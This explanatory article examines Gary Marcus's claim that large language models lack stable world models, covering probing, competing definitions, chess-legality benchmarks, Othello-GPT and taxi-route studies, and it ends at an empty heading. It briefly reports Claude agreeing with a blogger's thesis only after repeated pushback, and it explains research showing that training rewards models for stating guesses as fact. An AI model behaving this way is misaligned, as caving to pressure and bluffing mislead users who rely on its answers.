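# Gary Marcus's claim that large language models lack stable world models

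## What does Marcus say language models lack?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of generative AI. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he rose to prominence in 2023, when he testified before the US Senate alongside OpenAI head Sam Altman.

Marcus's main technical objection to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is that they lack a world model, a lasting internal record of the people, objects and events that their text is about. He argues that this is why they state falsehoods and contradict themselves. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally have responded with evidence that such networks do encode board positions, maps and dates. Much of the disagreement is about what "world model" means.

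### Language models and how researchers look inside them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the settings to make the actual next piece more probable. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

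The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. Programmers don't decide what these numbers stand for, so to find out whether they encode some fact, researchers train a probe, a deliberately simple function that predicts the fact from the activations. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes the procedure for a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. The experimenters fed it unfinished games, recorded the activations at each of its eight layers, and trained probes to predict the state of the board from them. If a probe also does well on new games, the activations contain information about the board.

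The network may not use the information its activations carry, though. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they overwrite some activations and see whether the output changes to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a classic case from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation tracked the review's sentiment. The network wrote favourable continuations when they held that neuron at one and unfavourable ones when they held it at zero.

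SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, kept a record of the locations and properties of a set of blocks, and anyone who read the code could find it. This record is an explicit world model, a data structure that designers build into a program. An implicit model is one that a network acquires in training, so researchers have to look for it. According to Quanta Magazine, handcrafted models like SHRDLU's could not cope with realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether.

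### The definition

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some part of the world.

Marcus illustrates updating with an example from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. A foraging ant wanders in loops but can still head straight home because it updates an estimate of its position as it moves. The estimate is what programmers call a variable, a slot that stays the same while its content changes. The ant's variable describes only the ant, whereas a database of people has a record for each person, with entries such as address and telephone number. When someone moves house, a clerk changes the address and leaves the rest of the record as it was. This is roughly what it means for a world model to be persistent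 and stable.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discuss a richer example in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), in the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* It comes from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's book *Farmer Boy*. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, snatches the wallet and counts the money twice. On Marcus and Davis's account, a reader builds up a record of Almanzo, Thompson and the wallet, and adds each event as it happens. The reader can then tell whether Thompson knew, before Almanzo spoke, that the wallet was gone, even though Wilder never says. To make this possible, the record has to include what characters believe and when they believe it, as well as the objects in the story.

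Marcus writes that world models can be incomplete and partly wrong as long as they are trustworthy, but he does not say how trustworthy they must be.

### How the idea developed

Marcus's demand for separate records of individuals goes back to *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book about human cognition. The opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, sets out three hypotheses: that the mind represents abstract relations between variables, that it builds structured representations out of smaller ones, and that it keeps representations of individuals apart from representations of kinds. His later complaint about LLMs grew out of this distinction between individuals and kinds.

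Marcus illustrated the problem with an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino. Three-year-olds saw a stuffed bear in a colourful bib and heard "This is Zavy." The experimenter moved the bear, took off the bib, put an identical second bear in the old spot and dressed it in the bib. Asked which one was Zavy, the children chose the first bear. Marcus gave a version of the task to a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, and it responded with the name more strongly to the second bear. The network had tied "Zavy" to whatever features were present when it received the name, including the bib and the central position, and it could not track a particular bear as those features changed. As a remedy, Marcus suggested a mental database with a record for each individual. It would have to be more flexible than a computer address book, since people can add a new field to their record of a friend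 whenever they learn a new kind of fact.

In 2001, Marcus limited this criticism to multilayer perceptrons as researchers usually conceived them. He stressed that some networks can implement symbols and records, and nothing in his argument rules out a neural network that keeps track of individuals.

*Rebooting AI* applied the point to machine reading. Marcus and Davis argued that Google Translate turns a story into French sentence by sentence without building a cognitive model, their term for a record of the story. The smallest unit of a cognitive model is an "object file", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman for the record of a single object and its properties.

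In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus criticized GPT-2, an early LLM. He wrote that a cognitive model must include at least some entities, some of their properties, and information about time and events. For example, a listener who hears that someone put two books on an empty shelf and then added another understands that the shelf now holds three books. GPT-2 did badly at tracking such changes. Given a sentence about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it answered that they were at "my mom's house". Marcus concluded that such systems have "no representation of the properties of individual entities as they evolve over time". He thought more text would not help, and compared waiting for cognitive models to emerge from larger training sets to waiting for a miracle.

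In a footnote to the same paper, Marcus anticipated the reply that researchers would later make. "Hair-splitters", he wrote, might point to internal states of game-playing networks that partly correlate with the contents of a classical model. He answered that those systems' poor transfer to new circumstances undermines any strong claim of this sort. This objection concerns the quality of the internal states and leaves open the possibility that they encode something.

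In a later interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that LLMs do not really have a representation of what a man, a woman or a boat is. This claim is about kinds, so it is wider than his claim about individuals. On Marketplace in December 2025, he called for systems in which people partly program the rules of the world into the algorithms, which would mean using explicit models.

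### Three claims in one essay

The 2025 essay runs together three claims of very different strength.

One of Marcus's claims is that LLMs contain no explicit model. He writes that you cannot point to the place where an LLM stores everything about Mr. Thompson, or to the procedure that updates it. This is correct as a description of how engineers design LLMs, and only an LLM with such a store built in would be a counterexample. Connecting an LLM to a database or a search engine gives the combined system an explicit record (Marcus calls web search a partial workaround) but doesn't change the network itself. However, the lack of a built-in store is weak evidence that an LLM has no model, because networks can learn identifiable representations that nobody designed. Radford and colleagues, for example, found a neuron that had learned to track the sentiment of Amazon reviews.

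Marcus also makes a much bolder claim, that LLMs learn no model of anything. "Everything that they do is through mimicry," he writes. A single LLM would refute this if a simple probe could read the state of some situation from its activations, and if changing those activations changed the output to match the new state. Marcus himself mentions a network that comes close to being such a counterexample, one trained on the board game Othello. He calls its world model "alleged", but also the only solid result of the kind he has seen. The network learned from game moves rather than ordinary language, so it bears more on what neural networks can learn than on what LLMs do learn.

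The claim that best fits the essay's title is that LLMs learn no model that is reliable and updatable. No single experiment can settle this, because a few successes or failures would not show whether the claim is true. High accuracy across many situations, including long series of changes, reworded descriptions and unfamiliar material, would be evidence against it. Judging the claim also requires a standard, and Marcus offered one in the interview with Hoffmann. An AI system should be able to watch a film that was not in its training data, build a model of what is going on, and answer questions about motives, jokes and irony about as reliably as an average person.

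Marcus repeatedly writes in the essay that LLMs never induce a "proper" world model, which could mean an explicit model, a real one or a dependable one. His main evidence, that LLMs make illegal moves in chess, bears directly on whether the model is dependable. Showing that no model exists would take further argument.

### Two rival definitions

Other researchers use the term "world model" differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several more definitions, most of them informal. Two precise definitions are relevant here.

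Li and colleagues start from probing. Take a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a neural network that drives the motors. The world is the living room, and a useful simplification of it is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function, for instance a linear one, maps its activations to that position. In symbols, let $\alpha$ turn the room into a camera image, $f_1$ turn the image into activations, $g$ be the probe, and $\varphi_1$ take the room straight to the floor plan. Then the condition is

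$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

so that the route through the camera and the network ends at the same point as the direct route. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ have to be simple, because with unlimited freedom one could find a "model" in almost anything.

Even so, the condition is too easy to meet, and Li and colleagues add three tests. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the position from the input itself. If a sensor also fed the robot's coordinates into the network, finding them in the activations would not show that the network had learned them. Text raises the same problem, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of some relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read the position from the output. A network trained to report the position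 has to encode it, but the position can't be read from a command such as "turn left". The model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Overwriting the encoded position with one beside the wall should make the robot steer as it would beside a wall.

This is a much weaker requirement than Marcus's. Li and colleagues don't require a set of entities or a lasting record. They accept models that are approximate or "local", meaning that they work only in a limited domain, and they suspect that no one will find more than that in a general-purpose system. They also allow that a network may mix a world model with brittle rules of thumb. An LLM could therefore pass all their tests and still make the errors that Marcus complains of. Flawless behaviour wouldn't show that a system has a world model either, since a program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe from a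 lookup table that doesn't deserve to be called a model.

The second definition appears in the first footnote of Marcus's 2025 essay. He contrasts his own usage with that of a recent DeepMind paper, in which a world model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and a choice of action. The description matches *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which defines a world model as an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from representations of the current state alone, which Li and colleagues study.

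Their main result is a theorem about competent agents. Suppose an agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and that its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

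For an event that happens half the time and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and 0.01 when $n$ is 5,001. The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For example, if a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its first action shows which is more likely to succeed. With enough such choices, the probabilities can be estimated closely.

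The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely and whose rules never change, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It shows that an agent that succeeds at long chains of goals has a model that predicts the next state, but not that an agent that fails lacks one. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't infer anything useful about the environment from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, however good those choices are.

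Marcus finds this work interesting and says it converges to a degree with his own argument, but his intuition is that such functions will not be enough for artificial general intelligence. He has in mind something closer to a physics engine, the part of a video game that tracks particular objects and their properties. He concedes that the definition of "state" is open, and that perhaps any sort of model would count if the definition were broad enough. He is right, and this narrows the disagreement considerably. If a state is a full list of entities and their properties, a function that predicts the next state accurately has to take account of everything in Marcus's database. The remaining dispute is over the format. Marcus wants separate records that someone can inspect and correct, while Richens and colleagues show only that the information can be recovered from what the agent does.

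## Do hallucinations and illegal chess moves show that a world model is missing?

Marcus infers the missing model mostly from mistakes. His argument has these steps:

1. A system with a stable, accurate model of a situation would not make certain errors about it.
2. LLMs make those errors.
3. Therefore LLMs have no such model.

One of Marcus's examples is his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor and comedian whom an LLM described as British. The first page of Shearer's Wikipedia entry gives his birthplace as Los Angeles, and Marcus found thousands of other articles about where Shearer grew up. Marcus adds that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American another, depending on small details of the context. This variation matters more than the mistake itself, because a database with a wrong entry would return the same wrong answer every time. Answers that change without new information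 suggest that the model has no stable record of Shearer's nationality. But Marcus does not report how often the answer changed.

Marcus's chess example involves a situation that changes with every move. At his request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Playing White, o3 tried exd7+, in which a pawn captures a knight on d7 and gives check. The move was illegal because the pawn was pinned. It stood between White's king and Black's queen, and the rules forbid any move that exposes one's own king to attack. Acher reported that he could quickly get o3 to make an illegal move, after four moves on one occasion and six on another.

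ChatGPT made a similar error with a queen. When Marcus asked, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it then made that move in an actual game. Marcus concludes that the system can repeat the rules but never connects them to a model of the board.

### What follows from an error

The argument assumes that a system with a good model will always use it. Let $M$ stand for having an accurate model, $U$ for using it, and $E$ for making the error. The first step is plausible only in the form

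$$(M \land U) \rightarrow \neg E$$

and from $E$ it then follows only that $M$ or $U$ is false. The system may have no model, or a poor one, or a good one that failed to affect the answer. In a technical note, Marcus himself mentions evidence for this last possibility. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt argued that LLMs can encode small sets of simple propositions faithfully but do not decode them faithfully. Marcus suspects that the encoding will also turn out to be unreliable once the propositions become more numerous and complex, though he calls this an intuition.

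The pinned-pawn move is weak evidence that o3 had no model of the board at all. The move follows the rule for how pawns capture, and a white pawn and a black knight were on the relevant squares. To see that it is illegal, a player has to relate the pawn to its own king and the piece pinning it. So o3 may have had most of the position right and missed the pin, although it may also have produced a familiar-looking capture that fit the position by luck.

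Marcus has a better argument based on when the errors occur. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, but by the middle of the game there are billions, so a system that copies recorded games should play well at first and then make more errors. He says LLMs do this. However, a system that updates an imperfect internal board would also get worse as the game went on. If each update were correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the board was still right after 60 updates would be $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by looking inside the network, as they have done with small networks trained only on chess games.

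### How well language models play now

ChessBench, a benchmark for LLMs, measures what it calls coherence, the share of individual moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. The figures below come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July for a blogger. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915. If $m$ is its share of legal moves and $g$ its share of clean games, then

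$$m \times g = 0.915, \qquad m \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{0.915}{m} \ge 0.915$$

At most 8.5% of its games therefore contained an illegal move. GPT-5.5 scored 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810, Claude Fable 5 0.764 and o3 0.716.

The summary attributes both the illegal moves and the weak play to the lack of an adequate internal board. The benchmark's rankings don't fit this explanation very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest playing strength, at 1149 on chess's Elo scale, while the more coherent GPT-5.4 reached only 1029. If weak play were simply a result of losing track of the board, the more coherent model should be the stronger player.

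The summary's main evidence is an experiment in which a list of the legal moves raised Claude Opus's rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This shows that working out which moves are legal was a large part of the difficulty. It does not show whether the model had lost track of the pieces or had tracked them correctly but failed to apply the rules, and the summary includes this caveat. A missing board model can't explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal, because a player can copy a legal move from the list without knowing the position. The summary's conclusions also call for caution because, in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), the blogger, who signs as jonathan, recounts that Claude at first disputed his thesis and agreed only after repeated pushback.

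Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, gave the models much more help. At each turn a model could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves. Its opponent picked moves at random. Even so, models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average, and 71.9% of their games ended because they failed to give a valid instruction. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, won 45.4% of their games, and 24.4% of their games ended in this kind of failure. One of them, o3 at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games. Since the models could look up the board and the legal moves, the failures are stronger evidence of trouble following a procedure than of trouble remembering a position.

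Against a real chess engine, the best model that Kolasani and colleagues tested, o3 at its low setting, reached an Elo rating of only 758. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 led the same benchmark with 1532, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that much higher should score about 99% against the weaker one.

Another ranking covers models released up to November 2026. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt: 99.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 99.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, each at its best-rated setting. The Gemini and Claude figures rest on only 13 and 11 games. No version of Claude Opus in the ranking falls below 85%, which makes the 8% from ChessBench look like a product of that particular test. The ranking also shows how much written reasoning helps:

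| Model | Legal moves with reasoning | Legal moves without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% (medium setting) | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.7% (high setting) | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.7% (high setting) | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.2% (high setting) | 90.1% |

These rates are less impressive over a whole game. If errors are independent, a model that makes 99.5% of its moves legally has only a $0.995^{40}$, or about 82%, chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. Still, Marcus's 2025 description of LLMs as lost by the middle of the game no longer fits the best ones, at least when they are given the current position. Each prompt in this test contains that position as well as the earlier moves. The models therefore have to work out which moves are legal, but they don't have to keep the record of the board that Marcus's definition requires.

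Reasoning models can also write such a record for themselves. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet printed the whole list of moves at every turn and that Claude 3.5 Haiku tried to store the board in code. It also describes casual games in which o3 played catastrophically, although it did well under a different prompt. The suspected cause was a request to play "blindfolded", which may have discouraged o3 from writing the position down. If so, an observer who saw only those games would have wrongly concluded that o3 lacked an ability it showed under the other prompt.

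### Human errors and rewarded guesses

Scott Alexander replied to Marcus in 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people make mistakes about the world too, and nobody concludes that they have no world models. He gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Alexander also points to dreams, in which absurd events seem reasonable, and to a well-known experiment about a woman called Linda. After reading a description of her, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

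Alexander thinks people's "complicated messy thought patterns" only approximate a world model, and only when they perform well. He suggests that both brains and LLMs may start with simple pattern-matching and build up to modelling the world as they grow, though his confidence in this is close to 50-50.

His examples show that a system can have a useful model and still make silly mistakes. They don't show that GPT-3 had such a model, since a child and a network can get similar scores in different ways, and he tested only one child. Chess is also a harder case for him than the Linda problem, because an adult who can explain that queens don't jump over knights will seldom try it with the board in view. The ChessBench summary puts human coherence at about 1.0 without giving measurements. But tournament rules include penalties for illegal moves, so people must sometimes make them, and the difference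 is one of degree.

Hallucinations have a rival explanation that doesn't mention world models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects $p$ points from a guess and zero from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, guessing would pay only when

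$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a network learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the network to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

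This account also fits another of Marcus's examples well, a summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times that paired real authors with invented books. A system that lacks an author's latest title, and has been trained to favor a plausible answer over none, will make one up. Unlike Marcus's account, Kalai's also explains why a model would present a guess as fact instead of answering "I don't know." A database with gaps would produce invented answers too if its designers rewarded it for filling them. A system with no world model could avoid hallucination by declining to answer, so a low rate of hallucination isn't evidence of a world model either.

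Shearer's nationality, however, was not a rare fact, and rewards for guessing don't explain why a network that had probably encountered it many times in training would be unsure of it. Marcus's account does explain this, because it holds that the network reconstructs each answer from fragments of text and has no single entry to look up. Rewards for guessing also don't explain why a model loses track of a chess position, which is completely determined by the moves played, though they might explain why the model then confidently offers a move anyway. The two accounts are compatible, since Marcus's concerns how well a network stores and retrieves information, and the account based on rewards concerns what it does when it is unsure.

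### Do successes count as evidence?

If errors on a task are evidence against a world model, correct answers on it must be evidence for one, because a world model that makes errors less likely makes correct answers more likely. Marcus has been reluctant to draw this conclusion. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying lack of cognitive models had been fixed. He offered to bet that he and Davis would still find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same, but he disagreed with Marcus about what the failures meant.

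A much greater success came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the result as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day.

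This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's statement that everything LLMs do is mimicry, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. If "mimicry" includes new combinations of familiar methods, then much of human mathematics is mimicry too, and the word no longer implies that a world model is missing.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI did it alone. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof without him. He also credits Lean, which he classes as symbolic AI, and its library mathlib, over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. Few other fields have anything like this, so he doubts that the method will carry over to medicine, business or robotics. He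 compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on special-purpose brute force that did not generalize to much else.

His point about human guidance is fair for this proof but not for all of the year's mathematics. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasted Alpöge's long collaboration with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

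Marcus's essay on the proof does not mention world models, but his point about Lean is part of an older argument. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that reliable answers about objects in the world require world models, which neurosymbolic systems can provide. These systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or databases. One of their examples links ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data. ChatGPT alone might give the wrong distance between Chicago and Tokyo, but the combined system turns the question into a formal query and looks the distance up. Belle and Marcus make a similar case for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes steps and Lean checks them.

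Lean supplies something Marcus says LLMs lack. While someone builds a proof, it keeps an exact list of what they have assumed and what they still have to show, updates the list after each step and rejects any step that breaks the rules. A language model that works with Lean can lose track, take an invalid step and try again without making the final proof wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that Claude can reliably keep such a list by itself.

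A checker like Lean can only accept or reject the steps it receives, though, so someone or something has to propose steps worth checking. If a proof took 20 steps with ten options at each, a blind search would face $10^{20}$ possibilities, and real proofs are far longer. Lean's check makes the finished proof trustworthy, but Claude and Alpöge together must have supplied most of the direction needed to find it.

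Queen, a chess-playing language model from Princeton, includes a board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It has a rating of 2697, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Without that network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This supports Marcus's view that a separate component can supply what a language model lacks. It gives less support to his case for symbols, because the component is itself a neural network that learned to judge positions. It also doesn't show that language models in general need such help, because Queen's language model is small.

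Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic methods probably necessary but not sufficient. They point out that LLMs with access to tools still struggle with word problems, partly because they lack the common sense to turn a problem into the right calculation. This is a serious problem for the idea that an external program can provide the world model. A chess program can update its board from the moves alone, but a database for *Farmer Boy* would need an entry for what Mr. Thompson knew about his wallet, which readers have to infer. An LLM writing that entry would have to understand the scene before the database could help.

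## What do networks trained on games and routes learn about the world behind the moves?

When a commercial LLM makes an illegal chess move, it may have no model of the board or only an unreliable one. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers train small networks from scratch only on sequences of moves, in worlds simple enough to describe exactly. Anything such a network encodes about the board must come from the moves, and researchers can check it square by square.

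### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known of these networks, Othello-GPT, which was trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

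Othello-GPT received each game as a string of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares players can fill. It got no information about the grid, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games erred 5.17% of the time. Memorization can't explain the 0.01% rate, because when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

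They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while their nonlinear probe was a small neural network. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

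A nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself from the list of moves. The same kind of probe did badly on the activations of an untrained network, which is evidence against this.

To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took an unfinished game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading for that square changed. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the edits cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

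The strongest part of the evidence is that Othello-GPT's predictions followed the rules even for impossible board positions. A network that had only stored common continuations would have nothing to retrieve for them. The result meets the "causal" criterion for a world model and is hard to describe as mimicry.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encoded the board more simply than it had seemed to. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white.

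The difference makes sense mathematically. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can't multiply $m$ by $t$, so it can't recover the colour even if the network encodes both. The simpler code also made editing easier. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

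Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts as well as its internal board. In the second half of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short logical rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. One such rule detects when a particular diagonal makes a move legal. These local rules mostly depend on the contents of squares, so they are compatible with an internal board, but a collection of them could easily have gaps.

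Other researchers have reproduced the main finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that they learn the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit a network's internal representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe, so the networks had not built a separate representation for each game.

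### From Othello to language models

Marcus conceded little when he called Othello the only solid result of its kind. He was looking for a generative AI system that keeps a complete model of something at least moderately complex and uses it reliably. As far as he knew in 2025, nobody had systematically derived such models anywhere else, even in more complicated games. If he meant that nobody had found an internal board in a harder game, the claim was already doubtful. Chawla and colleagues cite Adam Karvonen's 2024 study of chess-playing networks as a comparable result. Marcus's demand for a complete model that the system uses reliably is harder to meet.

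In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of DeepLearning.AI, called Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models. He had "little doubt" that LLMs trained on human text build them too. He also noted that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, which he found hard to explain unless LLMs understand the world to some extent.

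Ng's inference has some merit. Othello-GPT and LLMs have the same basic design, and both learn by predicting what comes next. If tracking the hidden board helps a network predict moves, tracking people and objects should help it predict stories. The Othello result also refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences cannot learn a model of what produces them.

But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves completely determine the board, the rules never change, and Li and colleagues supplied 20 million games on a 64-square board. Text describes a vast number of situations, most incompletely and some falsely. A network might learn a full model when one small world explains all its data, and rely on rougher methods when the data come from many different worlds. Yuan and Søgaard's experiment doesn't show that language models learn a full model from ordinary text, because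 theirs learned the board from Othello games. Li and colleagues left open whether their results would extend to natural language.

Wu (2026) objects in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that someone who can use a map can't necessarily make one. The interventions show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. This matters for Marcus's film test, which requires a system to build a model of people and events it has never encountered. Wu accepts Ng's claim if "world model" means only the board representation that the network demonstrably uses.

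### The taxi network

A network can also predict well with a poor world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves can therefore be weak evidence that a network tracks the board.

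Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a network with an accurate model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should accept the continuations that are valid in one and reject them in the other.

They applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third on random routes. All three seemed to do very well at first. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

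The networks did much worse on the stricter tests. One test measured whether a network accepted the same continuations after two routes that led to the same place with the same destination. The random-route network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes that the random-route network generated. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the impossible streets.

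The practical effect appeared when detours were added. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-route network did much better, with 97% of its routes valid when half the turns were replaced and 74% when three quarters were.

Training data had the same effect in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, and the one trained on championship games failed them. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random games show the full range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. The famous board representation inside the Othello network therefore comes from training data especially good for learning the rules. Human writing is more like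 the championship games, since people choose their words for a purpose.

The team also tested some LLMs of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements. In 2025, Vafa and other collaborators found a similar gap in physics. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when the researchers adapted it to related tasks.

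### A good map and a lost driver

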